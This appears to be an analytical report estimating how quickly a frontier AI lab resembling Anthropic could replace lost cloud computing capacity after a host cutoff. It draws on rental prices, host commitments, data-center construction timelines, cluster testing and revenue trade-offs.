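| H100, mid-October | $2.74 in completed deals, $3.53 as advertised | Not available |
| H200, late November | $6.53 | Down 16% since early November |
| B200, November 28 | $9.52 | Up 4.7% in a week, but down about 9% since early November on another index |
| B300, November 28 | $10.85 | Down 5.7% in a week, and down 24% since mid-October on another index |
| Blackwell in small clusters at SpaceX, late November | $10 to $12 | Cut from $15 to $15.50 |

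The price measures are not comparable with each other. An H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and that difference cannot explain a rent more than twice as high. Within one measure, the direction is fairly clear. B200 rents rose steeply from late August to a peak in early November and have since fallen by a small part of that rise.

JPMorgan estimated in June that makers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. New American rules also stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which SemiAnalysis expects to leave more chips for American customers. A lab cut off in the second half of 2027 will probably find more spare capacity than one cut off in the summer of 2026 would have. However, these rental prices come from a market in which nobody had suddenly asked for an extra gigawatt, and a large displaced lab would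 push them back up just by looking for capacity.

### Who owns the chips, and who has booked them

The 29% of the world's AI computing not held by the five biggest owners belongs to Chinese companies, SpaceX and many smaller specialist hosts, among others. Musk put the number of these specialists at more than 200 in a post quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, and he predicted that most would fail or merge because lenders had stopped financing them. He competes with them, so he is not a neutral source. If he is right, their GPUs would go to other owners, but a displaced lab that rented from one of them might lose its host before the contract ended.

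Large hosts rarely publish how much of their capacity is unsold, but their contracts with the two biggest renters show how much they have promised. In the table below, the figures for Anthropic's capacity at Amazon and Google, in gigawatts, come from Anthropic's May announcement.

| Host | Accelerators it can offer | Already promised to large labs |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium, GPUs | Up to 5 GW to Anthropic, with nearly 1 GW of it new in 2026; 2 GW of Trainium to OpenAI |
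| Google | TPUs, GPUs | 5 GW to Anthropic, through a joint deal with Broadcom, starting in 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPUs, its own Maia chips | $250 billion of services to OpenAI; at least $44.9 billion to Anthropic |
| Oracle | GPUs, with TPUs planned for 2027 | $300 billion of services to OpenAI |
| SpaceX | GPUs | Perhaps 950 MW to Anthropic by December 2026; 110,000 GPUs to Google |

Amazon and Google have promised OpenAI and Anthropic 12 GW, about six times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Most of that capacity does not exist yet. Hosts already have customers waiting for each new building, so a displaced lab would need a place near the front of the queue, which it may already have. If SpaceX stopped hosting Anthropic, for example, Amazon and Google would already owe Anthropic several gigawatts and could try to deliver some of it early. OpenAI would have a similar claim on Oracle.

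SpaceX may soon become a larger source of spare GPUs than its present size suggests. Nomura expects it to take 20% to 40% of next year's shipments of Nvidia's standard Blackwell cabinet, the NVL72 rack, which is probably far more than Grok needs. Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the company's lease with SpaceX would not run past the middle of 2027, while Musk says that Anthropic will very likely stay and wants much more. Both sides are negotiating in public, so neither statement is a reliable forecast. If Anthropic leaves, SpaceX will have several hundred megawatts to rent out.

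It might not rent them to every lab, though. Musk has sued OpenAI, and Axios reports that part of the appeal of the Anthropic deal was the chance to help a rival of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A host's spare capacity is useful only to labs the host is willing to deal with. But Musk dropped his hostility to Anthropic within three months, once $15 billion a year was at stake.

### Idle machines and occupied ones

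Some spare capacity is idle, and the rest is in use by someone else. Idle machines are scarce because an empty GPU earns nothing and loses value quickly. They tend to be between tenants, like the 50,000 H200s, or unsold because the seller overestimated demand. A lab can use them as soon as it signs a contract.

Underused machines are a larger source of computing. SpaceX was using its GPUs at Colossus 1 before May, but it could move that work elsewhere with little disruption. Few hosts with growing businesses are in that position, since most have customers or in-house researchers who would use the spare chips.

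A lab can also outbid other customers for machines they are fully using. Hosts sell some capacity by the hour or on short contracts, and under the standard cloud terms Amazon and Google can drop a customer on 30 days' notice. A host could refuse to renew hundreds of small customers and rent their GPUs to the lab. Small renters at SpaceX were paying up to $15.50 an hour until November while large ones paid $10 to $12, so a lab might have to beat the higher price. Small customers' GPUs are also often scattered over many sites, which suits serving and experiments but not a large training run.

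Outbidding other customers for computing is expensive even for the richest labs. Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second, and attributed the increase largely to its short-term capacity.

The chips a host uses for its own work would be very hard to free up. Microsoft or Google could pause internal projects and rent out the chips, but both compete with the lab, and their own AI research becomes more valuable if a cutoff cripples a rival. Chips on long contracts to another lab are practically unavailable, because the host would have to break one enormous contract to win another.

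How much computing the lab could recover depends on what its old host does with the machines. Suppose the host rents them to a bank that was using another cloud. The bank then gives up its old GPUs, and the lab can try to rent those. If enough customers moved this way, the lab could get most of its capacity back without any new construction. But if the host keeps the machines to train its own model, as Musk has said SpaceX might, the rental market shrinks by the full amount that the lab lost. A host that wants the capacity badly enough to evict a customer paying billions of dollars is likely to keep it for its own use.

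### Replacing two gigawatts

Suppose a lab loses 2 gigawatts of Nvidia GPUs without notice, slightly more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Replacing them would take about seven sites the size of Colossus 1, at a little over 300 megawatts each. That would be around 1.5 million GPUs with that site's older chips, or about a million with Blackwell chips, at 2 kilowatts each. A million chips is 4% of what JPMorgan expects makers to ship in 2027, or about two weeks' worth. But most buyers reserve chips long in advance, and new chips can't be used without a building that has power and cooling for them.

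A million Blackwell GPUs at Google's price would cost about $8.4 billion a month. Anthropic could pay that for more than a year from its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, even without counting the savings from no longer paying the old host. So the number of machines available would be the limit, at least at first.

The estimates below of how much computing a lab could get access to are judgments based on the 2026 deals. They assume late-2026 market conditions, a lab willing to pay well above the usual rent, and no help from the host that cut it off.

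| Time after the cutoff | Nvidia GPUs the lab could probably rent | Share of the lost 2 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.1 to 0.4 GW | 5% to 20% |
| 3 months | 0.4 to 1 GW | 20% to 50% |
| 12 months | 1.5 GW or more | 75% or more |

The one-month range is based on Colossus 1. The high end requires a similar site to be available, and the low end is roughly the 50,000 H200s, which draw about 70 megawatts, plus small amounts from smaller hosts. The low end of the three-month range assumes one host supplies what SpaceX supplied by the end of June, or slightly less, and the high end requires two such hosts. Over a year, construction matters more than spare capacity. SpaceX's expanded deal and the nearly 1 GW that Amazon promised for 2026 would together give Anthropic about 2 GW in one year, but both hosts had started building before Anthropic needed the machines.

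Anthropic relies on SpaceX for closer to 1 GW of computing capacity than 2 GW. By the same estimates, it could replace between two fifths and all of that capacity during a 90-day notice period. Replacing all of it would depend on Amazon, Google or Microsoft bringing forward capacity that they have already committed to provide.

A lab that lost 2 GW of TPUs or Trainium would have a smaller pool of replacement chips to draw on than one that lost GPUs. EconoTimes found 34 companies advertising H100s in a single week in October, though their price lists don't include how many each one has. Nearly all Trainium is at Amazon, so if Amazon were the host that withdrew, the lab would have to do without Trainium for a year or more and compete for GPUs and TPUs instead. TPUs are becoming easier to find outside Google, but mostly in new buildings that already have a tenant. Anthropic has booked much of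 that space, so it would benefit more than a lab looking for a spare gigawatt.

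## How long does it take to bring a cluster into use?

If a lab rents a working cluster with a familiar kind of chip, it can probably resume a large training run there in two weeks to two months, and start serving sooner. Capacity that a host has promised but not finished installing has recently taken from about three months to more than two years to arrive. The fastest new site opened in four months, but reaching a gigawatt has taken 15 months to two and a half years.

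### Copying files and setting up

The most urgent files take little time to copy. A 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so it can copy a 10-terabyte checkpoint in about 13 minutes. A checkpoint is about that size for a model with nearly a trillion weights if the lab stores three four-byte numbers per weight, one for the weight and two for the optimizer. The text for a training run of fifteen trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, comes to 60 terabytes and takes 80 minutes to copy over the same link.

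Ten petabytes of data, which might include video, experiment records and old checkpoints, would take about nine days to copy over one link at full speed and nearly two weeks at a more realistic 70%. Ten links in parallel, also at 70%, would take a little over a day. Training can start before the copy finishes, because a run needs only the data it will read next.

The new host also has to provide storage fast enough for training. Saving a 10-terabyte checkpoint in one minute means writing about 170 gigabytes a second, and a cluster that its owner used only for serving may have far slower storage. The lab then sets up accounts, permissions and network connections. Most of this will be in place if the lab already uses the host. Otherwise, the setup would probably take several days to a week if both companies treat it as urgent.

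### If the old host blocks access first

All of this assumes that the old host lets the lab copy its files. Under Amazon's standard agreement, a departing customer has 30 days to retrieve them, unless Amazon ended the agreement for cause. That is long enough to move about 32 petabytes over one link at full speed. A lab locked out on the first day would have only the copies it had already made.

Suppose a lab loses access to its host on day 60 of a 90-day training run. If it has copied a checkpoint to another host every night, it loses at most a day of work. Without a copy, it needs up to 60 more days on a cluster of the same size to repeat the work, though the repeat should go somewhat faster because the engineers already know which settings work. A nightly copy would occupy a 100-gigabit link for about 1% of the day, and storing it would cost a few hundred dollars a month at ordinary cloud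 prices. Security is a stronger reason to avoid extra copies, since each one gives thieves another place to steal an unreleased model.

The lab must also keep its encryption keys outside the old host's key service, because the copies are unreadable without them.

A lab that lost its data could download public text again and use its released models to recreate synthetic data, but it would struggle to replace years of experiment records or answers that it paid experts to write. A court would probably be more willing to order a host to hand over files than to keep machines running, because a handover needs little supervision. Even an emergency order could take days.

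### Security at the new site

Before a lab puts its newest weights at an unfamiliar site, it has to work out who could steal them. Epoch AI points out that thousands of people from several organizations work on a gigawatt-scale project, which makes vetting them all hard. Construction often continues after tenants arrive. Anthropic was due to start using Colossus 2 in June 2026, and in the middle of that month the roof of the third building was half complete, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. SpaceX's own lab and Cursor, which makes coding tools, also use the site, so Anthropic has to keep its work separate from a direct rival's.

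The lab's security staff would reinstall the low-level software on the servers in case an earlier user had tampered with it. They would encrypt the disks and limit which of the host's employees could log in or enter the rooms. Labs publish little about how long this takes. Anthropic expected to have Colossus 1 within a month of announcing the lease, so it must have fitted its checks into that month or begun them earlier. A lab in a hurry could serve its older models at the site first and hold back the newest weights until its staff finished the security work.

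### Testing thousands of chips

A fault in one chip can stop a whole training run, so larger clusters fail more often. Crusoe, the company building OpenAI's Abilene site, cites measurements in which the average time between failures was 47 days for 8 GPUs, 8 hours for 1,024 and 1.8 hours for 16,384. Meta did somewhat better when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to AMD's *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap*. Faulty GPUs and memory caused over 47% of the interruptions.

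If failures rose in proportion to size, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 18 to 30 minutes. If a lab saves a checkpoint every half hour and needs 15 minutes to restart, each failure sets the run back about half an hour, including the lost work. With a failure every three hours, the lab loses about a sixth of its time, but with one every 20 minutes the run hardly advances. A frontier lab therefore needs software that swaps in spare machines without stopping the whole run, and it must get that software working on each new cluster.

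Engineers try to remove the worst machines before training starts. AMD's guide for customers accepting a new cluster starts with tests of each server, followed by tests of the network and the whole cluster. Google runs demanding tests for a few hours to several days because some faults appear only under prolonged heavy use, according to Google Cloud's *Proactive prevention*. Its tests also check for silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong answers without reporting an error.

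RDP, an Indian server vendor, advises running a new production cluster under load for at least 72 hours and says five to seven days is common for large or liquid-cooled clusters. It allows one to two weeks for the full set of tests on a cluster of several racks, including a real training job of 12 to 48 hours. A frontier lab's cluster is far larger, but testing its servers need not take proportionally longer, because engineers can test them all at once. Testing the network takes longer because engineers start with two servers and work up to the full cluster, and a bad cable can delay the next step.

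If another tenant has been using the cluster, the host has already found many of the bad parts, and a few days of testing may be enough. Serving can start even sooner, on the first racks that pass.

Failures continue after testing. Hoffman and Smith (2026), two Nvidia engineers, warned in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that above 10,000 GPUs, even a 0.01% failure rate means trouble every day.

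### Restarting the run

Once the cluster works, restarting takes little time if the chips are of the same kind. The lab loads its last checkpoint, divides the model among the new machines and continues training. Careful engineers would first test the new cluster by loading an older checkpoint, repeating a few hours of training that the old cluster had already done, and checking that the model's errors fell in the same way. A different kind of chip would add weeks or months for porting the software.

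Some of these steps can overlap. At a host the lab already uses, access, tests and a rehearsal should take two to four weeks. At a new host, security checks and unfamiliar storage could extend that to two months. These are estimates because labs don't publish logs of such moves.

### Waiting for capacity under contract

If no suitable cluster is free, the lab has to wait for a host to finish installing one. Recent deals show how long that can take.

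| Deal | Signed or disclosed | Promised delivery | Months from then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon, Trainium | April 20, 2026 | "Meaningful compute" within three months; nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 | 3 for the first part, 8 for the rest |
| Google and SpaceX, about 110,000 GPUs | June 5, 2026 | In stages through September, with the full fee from October | Up to 4 |
| Anthropic and AMD, up to 2 GW | July 2026 | First gigawatt in the first half of 2027 | About 6 to 11 |
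| Anthropic with Google and Broadcom, several GW of TPUs | April 6, 2026 | Starting in 2027 | 9 or more |
| TeraWulf, about 401 MW in Kentucky | July 2026 | Across 2027 and 2028 | About 6 to 29 |

The Amazon terms come from Anthropic (2026), and the Google and Broadcom terms come from Anthropic's announcement two weeks earlier. SpaceX's prospectus gives the schedule for Google. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes the lease with TeraWulf, a data-center developer.

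The quick deliveries came from hosts that had started building long before they signed. Amazon's largest site for Anthropic, at New Carlisle in Indiana, already had 910 megawatts running in March 2026, a month before the deal. Epoch AI lists no further buildings opening there until October, so the capacity promised within three months must have come from other sites or from buildings that had only just opened. A lab signing the same contract the day after a cutoff could not count on finding a host with a half-built gigawatt site and no tenant for it.

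Promised dates can also slip because some suppliers still have to find financing or scale up chip production. For example, Forkast identifies the chip in the AMD deal as the MI450, a new generation that AMD has to produce in large numbers first.

### How long four large sites took

The fastest well-known project is Colossus 1. xAI, now part of SpaceX, reportedly built the first half of the cluster in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. By Epoch AI's count, the site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in early September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025.

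Epoch AI dates construction with satellite images, permits and company statements. Its figures are for IT power, which covers only the computers; cooling and other equipment typically add about 30%. Where it could compare its estimates with other evidence, they differed by a factor of 1.5 or less. The table also draws on Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The opening date of the first Abilene buildings comes from *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a research firm that tracks energy and data-center projects.

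| Site | Work began | First large block | Near a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | About May 2024, in an old factory | 100,000 H100s after 4 months | Never planned at that size |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025, beside an existing building | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 15 months |
| New Carlisle (Project Rainier), Indiana | February 2024, on open land | 398 MW after 16 months | 910 MW after 25 months |
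| Abilene, Texas | Spring 2024, on open land | About 200 MW after roughly 16 months | 824 MW after roughly 30 months |

SpaceX was fast largely because it used existing buildings. Colossus 2 had its first block of chips in half the time Amazon needed when building on farmland. But even a finished building needs its rooms fitted out, racks installed and the network connected before a lab can use it. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days for this work after the roof is complete. At OpenAI's Shackelford County site in Texas, Epoch allows six months after the recorded completion of each building. A lab that took over an empty new building would therefore wait about half a year.

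The Abilene record is less certain than it looks in the table, because an outside observer can be months wrong about when a building opened. In April 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's working capacity after Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts were running, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Epoch AI then revised its estimate from 421 to 618 megawatts on October 28 and raised it to 824 on November 1.

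Problems may also continue after the building opens. Cleanview, citing The Information, reported that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of faults in power and cooling equipment. A displaced lab would have to plan for such interruptions at any site opened in a hurry.

### Clocks that start before the announcement

Companies' published construction times often start later than the first work visible in satellite images. Amazon's timeline for New Carlisle starts in September 2024 and has seven buildings running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to February 2024 and the first seven working buildings to June 2025, a span of 16 months, which is more than twice Amazon's figure.

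Power usually has the longest lead time. Crusoe applied for a permit for a 360-megawatt gas plant at Abilene five months before OpenAI announced its data-center program, Stargate. Crusoe ordered the first ten turbines the month before the announcement. For Colossus 2, SpaceX bought a former power station just over the Mississippi border that already had high-voltage lines. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* describes how SpaceX then brought in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting years for the utility. Cleanview counted 59 turbines by satellite in mid-May 2026, with about 1.3 GW of capacity.

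That shortcut created a legal risk. The NAACP and two environmental groups sued over turbines running without permits, and in May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down. SpaceX's AI company replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. If a judge granted the order, a tenant that had moved in after being cut off by its previous host could lose its computing capacity again.

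Chips have their own lead time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that buying tens of thousands of GPUs already involves long negotiations and delivery times, before anyone builds a data center to hold them. A host that fills a building in five months ordered the chips well before the building was finished.

Companies can also declare a cluster operational before it reaches its announced capacity. On January 17, 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and was the first gigawatt training cluster. Satellite images suggested the site had about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI does not put the site near a gigawatt until June.

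### How often sites run late

In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that developers would delay or never finish 30% to 50% of the data centers due that year (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). A satellite analysis by another firm, SynMax, found likely delays at 40% of AI sites, which the companies denied (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays*). SemiAnalysis objects that such claims come from forecasts that take every announced project seriously, including ones that were never realistic.

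A fairer test for a lab is to compare big sites already under construction with independent forecasts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted when several sites would pass 1 GW of total power, including cooling. New Carlisle was forecast for January 2026 and reached 1 GW in March. Colossus 2 was forecast for February and appears to have reached it by mid-June. Abilene was forecast for July and took until about November. A delay of two to four months is therefore a sensible allowance for a site visibly close to finished.

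The schedules for later sites are longer. Work began at five of OpenAI's other Stargate sites between mid-2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expects all five to be complete in late 2028, roughly three years later.

### Grid connections, packaging and memory

A lab that started a new site today would join a queue for grid power. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency counted 93 large AI data centers under construction that will need around 50 GW, as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. A data center takes two or three years to build, but a new high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long, according to *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026). Cleanview found that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia has grown from two years to as many as seven.

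Building a power plant on the site avoids part of that queue, but Cleanview reports waits of up to seven years for the large gas turbines that power companies normally use. Crusoe chose smaller turbines derived from jet engines, and the waits for those have been growing too. Its approach cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building without chips.

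The IEA also identified shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Packaging joins a processor to its stacks of fast memory, and few factories can do it for the most advanced chips. Three companies make nearly all of that memory. A lab with cash and an empty building could therefore still lack chips, unless it persuaded another buyer to give up its place in the queue.

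### Months for each route

The estimates below start on the day the lab and the host sign, and assume that the lab has its files and already runs its software on the cluster's kind of chip. A large block means a few hundred megawatts, tested well enough for a frontier training run. The ranges for clusters that are already running are judgments based on the steps above, and the construction ranges are based on the four sites.

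| Route | Months to a large block | Months to a full gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Running cluster at a host the lab already uses | 0.5 to 1 | One host is unlikely to have it |
| Running cluster at a new host | 1 to 2 | One host is unlikely to have it |
| Capacity that a host is already installing | 3 to 6 | 8 to 12 |
| Finished building with power but no equipment | 6 to 8 | Few single buildings are that large |
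| Converted building with its own power plant | 4 to 9 | 15 to 24 |
| Open land with power already arranged | 16 to 20 | 25 to 36 |
| Open land that needs a new high-voltage line | 48 to 72 | 48 to 72 or more |

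## How long would training and serving be disrupted?

A lab that lost its largest host without notice would probably lose between 0.8 and 2.7 months' worth of its total computing, spread over three and a half months to a year. If it put customers first, most would notice little after the first day or two. A big training run on the lost machines would probably stop for two to four weeks. With 90 days' notice, the lab would lose from almost nothing to 0.9 months' worth. If every major host left at the same time, it would lose eight to ten months' worth in the first year and might not survive.

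No host is publicly known to have cut off a frontier lab, so these figures are estimates based on how quickly labs have found, tested and adapted to new machines. The experience of other companies that lost a host provides a rough check.

### Counting the loss in compute-months

Compute-months measure the damage better than the length of the recovery does, because they also account for how much of the fleet is missing. A lab missing 5% of its machines for a year is much better off than one missing all of them for two months. One compute-month is the work that the lab's whole fleet, at its size just before the cutoff, does in a month. The loss is the missing share of the fleet, added up over time.

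Suppose a lab loses 40% of its computing capacity and regains 10 percentage points a month at a steady rate. It recovers fully in four months. The missing share averages 20% over that period, so the lab loses the equivalent of 0.8 months of its normal computing. If the capacity instead returned in equal batches at the end of each month, the loss would be 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0 months.

Labs are growing, so "missing" capacity has to mean the shortfall from what the lab would otherwise have had. Cape Fear Advisors counted $29.2 billion of fixed payments from Anthropic to its longer-term suppliers in 2027, or about $7.3 billion a quarter, up from $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2026. New machines from those suppliers could replace a departing host's, but Anthropic had planned to use them for something else, so they reduce the loss only if they come early.

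The measure also treats all chips as interchangeable, which flatters a lab whose replacement machines are scattered in small groups.

### Which steps overlap

On the day of the cutoff, a lab can redirect customers' requests to its other hosts, look for new machines, copy its files and start porting at the same time.

Security checks and hardware tests can't begin until the lab has access to a site. Serving then recovers gradually, while a large training run needs nearly the whole cluster.

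Moving training to an unfamiliar chip can take longer than either the port or the cluster setup alone, because the last tests of the port need the full cluster. Suppose the port takes four months, including two months of full-scale tests at the end, and the lab needs three months to find a cluster and get it working. The tests can't start until the end of the third month, so the move takes five months.

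### A lab with 2.5 gigawatts

The estimates below are for a lab resembling Anthropic at the end of 2026, with 2.5 GW of computing capacity. Its largest host supplies 1 GW, or 40%, all of it from Nvidia GPUs. Three other large hosts together supply 55%, and small hosts supply the remaining 5%. Serving uses 30% of the capacity, one big training run uses 20%, and experiments use 50%. The split between serving and research is close to the one in Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026.

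The supply of replacement machines follows the rates that SpaceX's 2026 deals suggest, and it grows evenly between the dates shown.

| Assumption | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement GPUs rented after 1 month | 0.4 GW | 0.1 GW |
| After 3 months | 1 GW | 0.4 GW |
| After 12 months | Already enough | 1.5 GW |
| Time to set up and test each batch | 2 weeks | 1 month |

These assumptions give the following losses. The recovery times run from the day the machines go dark.

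| Cutoff | Share of fleet missing on the first day | Compute-months lost | Time until the fleet is whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest host, 90 days' notice | 6% to 30% | 0 to 0.9 | 2 weeks to 6 months |
| Largest host, no notice, familiar replacement chips | 40% | 0.8 to 2.0 | 3.5 to 9 months |
| Largest host, no notice, unfamiliar replacement chips | 40% | 1.2 to 2.7 | 4 to 12 months |
| All major hosts, no notice | 95% | 8 to 10 in the first year | More than a year |

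### One host leaves with 90 days' notice

Anthropic will be in this position with SpaceX from early 2027. In the fast case, the lab has replaced nearly all of the gigawatt by the time the host leaves. In the slow case, it has replaced only a quarter and spends the next six months catching up.

The amount of compute lost depends mainly on whether another host has a large site to spare, and then on how much notice the lab gets. In the slow case, the lab loses 0.9 compute-months with 90 days' notice and 0.2 with 180. If it spent the first 30 of the 90 days trying to persuade the host to stay instead of preparing to move, it would lose 1.2.

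Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX end on different dates, which the simple case leaves out. Anthropic would therefore have early warning about the second if it received notice on the first. If each agreement covered half of the capacity, Anthropic would lose about 0.5 compute-months in the slow case.

Losing a smaller host would be far less disruptive. If a host supplying 15% of the fleet left, the lab would lose about 0.02 compute-months even in the slow case.

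### The largest host leaves overnight

Serving should recover first. The lab still has 60% of its computing, which is twice what its customers use, and it can stop experiments within hours to make room for customer traffic. If redirecting everything took a full day, customers would lose about as much service as they already lose in an ordinary quarter. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put disruption to Anthropic's Claude service for developers at roughly 20 hours over the 90 days to late April.

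Some evidence suggests that a lab with several hosts can keep operating when one fails. When Amazon's cloud failed on October 20, 2025, Claude stayed up, and Newsio (2025) credited Anthropic's use of several clouds. This evidence is weaker than it looks because analysts believed at the time that Google was serving most of Claude's traffic, so Anthropic may not have had much to move. It would have more to move today if SpaceX, which provides perhaps 40% of its computing, went down.

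The big training run is harder to protect. If it was on the lost machines, the lab has to free up half a gigawatt of capacity at a remaining host, test it and load the last checkpoint, which should take two to four weeks. If none of the remaining sites is that large, the run can't resume until the first big replacement site is ready, which will probably take two months or more.

For a lab that already uses the replacement chips, the disruption depends mostly on access to spare capacity. Moving from the slow supply of machines to the fast one saves about 1.0 compute-month, while cutting the set-up time for each batch from a month to two weeks saves 0.2. A signed contract for a data center with spare capacity therefore helps more than better engineering.

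If a lab has only ever used GPUs and its other hosts can spare only TPUs or Trainium, it needs one to three months to port serving and four to twelve months to port everything else. A newly ported model also runs slowly, so each new chip counts as half a chip for the first three months after the serving port.

This lab should first use its new chips to serve customers, and move its research onto the GPUs that this frees at its remaining hosts, rather than try to train on the new chips straight away. That way it loses 1.2 to 2.7 compute-months, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 if it kept the new chips idle until its research software ran on them. This only works for as many new chips as serving needs, since any beyond that have to do research.

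Porting speed matters about as much to this lab as the supply of spare machines. The lab loses 2.4 compute-months if machines are plentiful but porting is slow, and 2.1 if machines are scarce but porting is quick. Anthropic's experience with GPUs, TPUs and Trainium would therefore save it only about half a compute-month in a cutoff of this size. The benefit would be larger if the lab had lost a bigger share of its fleet, because serving could then use a smaller share of the replacement machines.

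### Every major host leaves together

The lab keeps only the 5% of its fleet at small hosts, and it has to rent from a much smaller market because the companies with the most machines have just left. This estimate assumes that the lab finds half as much computing in the first three months as in the other cases, needs one to two months to set up at each unfamiliar host, and has 0.75 to 1.5 GW after a year, which is 30% to 60% of its old computing.

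Even if the lab stopped all research, it would need between five months and about a year to serve as many customers as before. Most of its customers would have gone elsewhere by then. It would also have lost nearly all the AI agents that do its porting.

The most important assumption is that some hosts will still deal with the lab. If a government order barred every American company from hosting it, the lab would have almost nothing to rent, and money and engineering wouldn't help. How long the hosts stay away matters nearly as much. If they all suspended the lab for two weeks and then restored service, it would lose a little under half a compute-month, plus the time to restart. That is less than it would lose if only its largest host left, suddenly and permanently.

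### Customers, experiments or the main run

After the largest host leaves overnight, the lab has 60 points of computing left for work that used to take 100. The table shows some ways to divide those 60 points on the first day. The last column counts months of the lab's normal research computing, including the main run and experiments, until the fleet is back to full size. These figures are for a lab that is already familiar with the replacement chips.

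| Choice | Serving | Main training run | Experiments | Months of research computing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 30 | 20 | 50 | None |
| Protect customers and the main run | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1.1 to 2.8 |
| Protect customers, pause the main run | 30 | 0 | 30 | 1.1 to 2.8 |
| Halve serving | 15 | 20 | 25 | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Stop serving | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

If the lab protects customers, research absorbs the whole loss, so it loses a larger share of its machines than the fleet does. If the lab stops serving instead, it frees 30 points, which cover most of the gap. Research then falls short only in the first weeks, while more than 30 points are missing. Once research has what it needs, the lab restores serving as more machines arrive.

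Under the last choice in the table, stopping serving would cost Anthropic roughly $13 billion to $33 billion in revenue, because customers would lose the equivalent of 2.3 to 5.9 months of normal service. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17.0 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors, or $5.7 billion a month. Anthropic could cover the loss from its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

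It might not get the customers back, though. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by use, and Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future service, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. They can also move quickly. The US Department of War said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models in the roughly three months since the two fell out, according to Fortune (2026). The department had reasons to boast about this, but three months is shorter than any of the recoveries here.

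In ordinary times a lab would probably cut experiments to protect its paying customers and its main training run. The customers fund the replacement machines, and the run produces the next product. Experiments are also the easiest to cut, since the lab can drop the least promising first and lose less than their share of the computing suggests. It would save some more computing by moving free users to smaller models and rationing use at busy hours, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026.

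The lab has that choice only if its remaining hosts already run the work it wants to protect. If the lost host ran most of the serving and the remaining hosts held research clusters, the lab would have to convert those clusters to serving before it could protect users. It would also first have to port any model it had never run on those hosts' chips.

### What happened to other companies that lost a host

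Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other companies' applications, on May 19, 2026. The suspension was a mistake by an automated system that hit many accounts, and nobody at Google had warned Railway. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, give the times:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects the failure |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but the machines are stopped and the disks unreachable |
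| 23:54 | All disks are back |
| 01:38 | The network is back and traffic flows again |
| 04:00 | The main services work |
| 06:14 | The outage is over except for monitoring |

Google reversed its decision in under 20 minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Disks had to be restored before machines, and the network before traffic could resume. Railway then held back its customers' queued jobs so that they would not overload the system. A frontier lab would have to restore far more machines in the right order.

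Railway also had machines at Amazon and in its own data centers. They kept running, but within about an hour nobody could reach them, because the network's list of where to find each application was at Google. A lab with four hosts could have the same weakness if the software that assigns its jobs, or the system that checks its engineers' passwords, ran at only one of them. Anthropic has not published where its job-assigning software runs. The estimates above all depend on the remaining 60% continuing to work, and a weakness like this is the easiest way for that assumption to be false.

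A lab can also have that kind of weakness through a supplier. Info-Tech Research Group reports that a Google Cloud fault in June 2025 took down several Cloudflare services for about two and a half hours, because one of those services stored its data on systems that depended on Google.

Accidents like these usually end within a day. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists a power failure that disrupted Google's London region for about six hours and a Microsoft outage in November that lasted more than 24. The Microsoft outage hit OpenAI and Anthropic, but the services listed as affected are office tools such as Teams and Outlook, so it probably did little to their models. Unlike an expulsion, an accident leaves the customer's machines in place, with the host working to bring them back.

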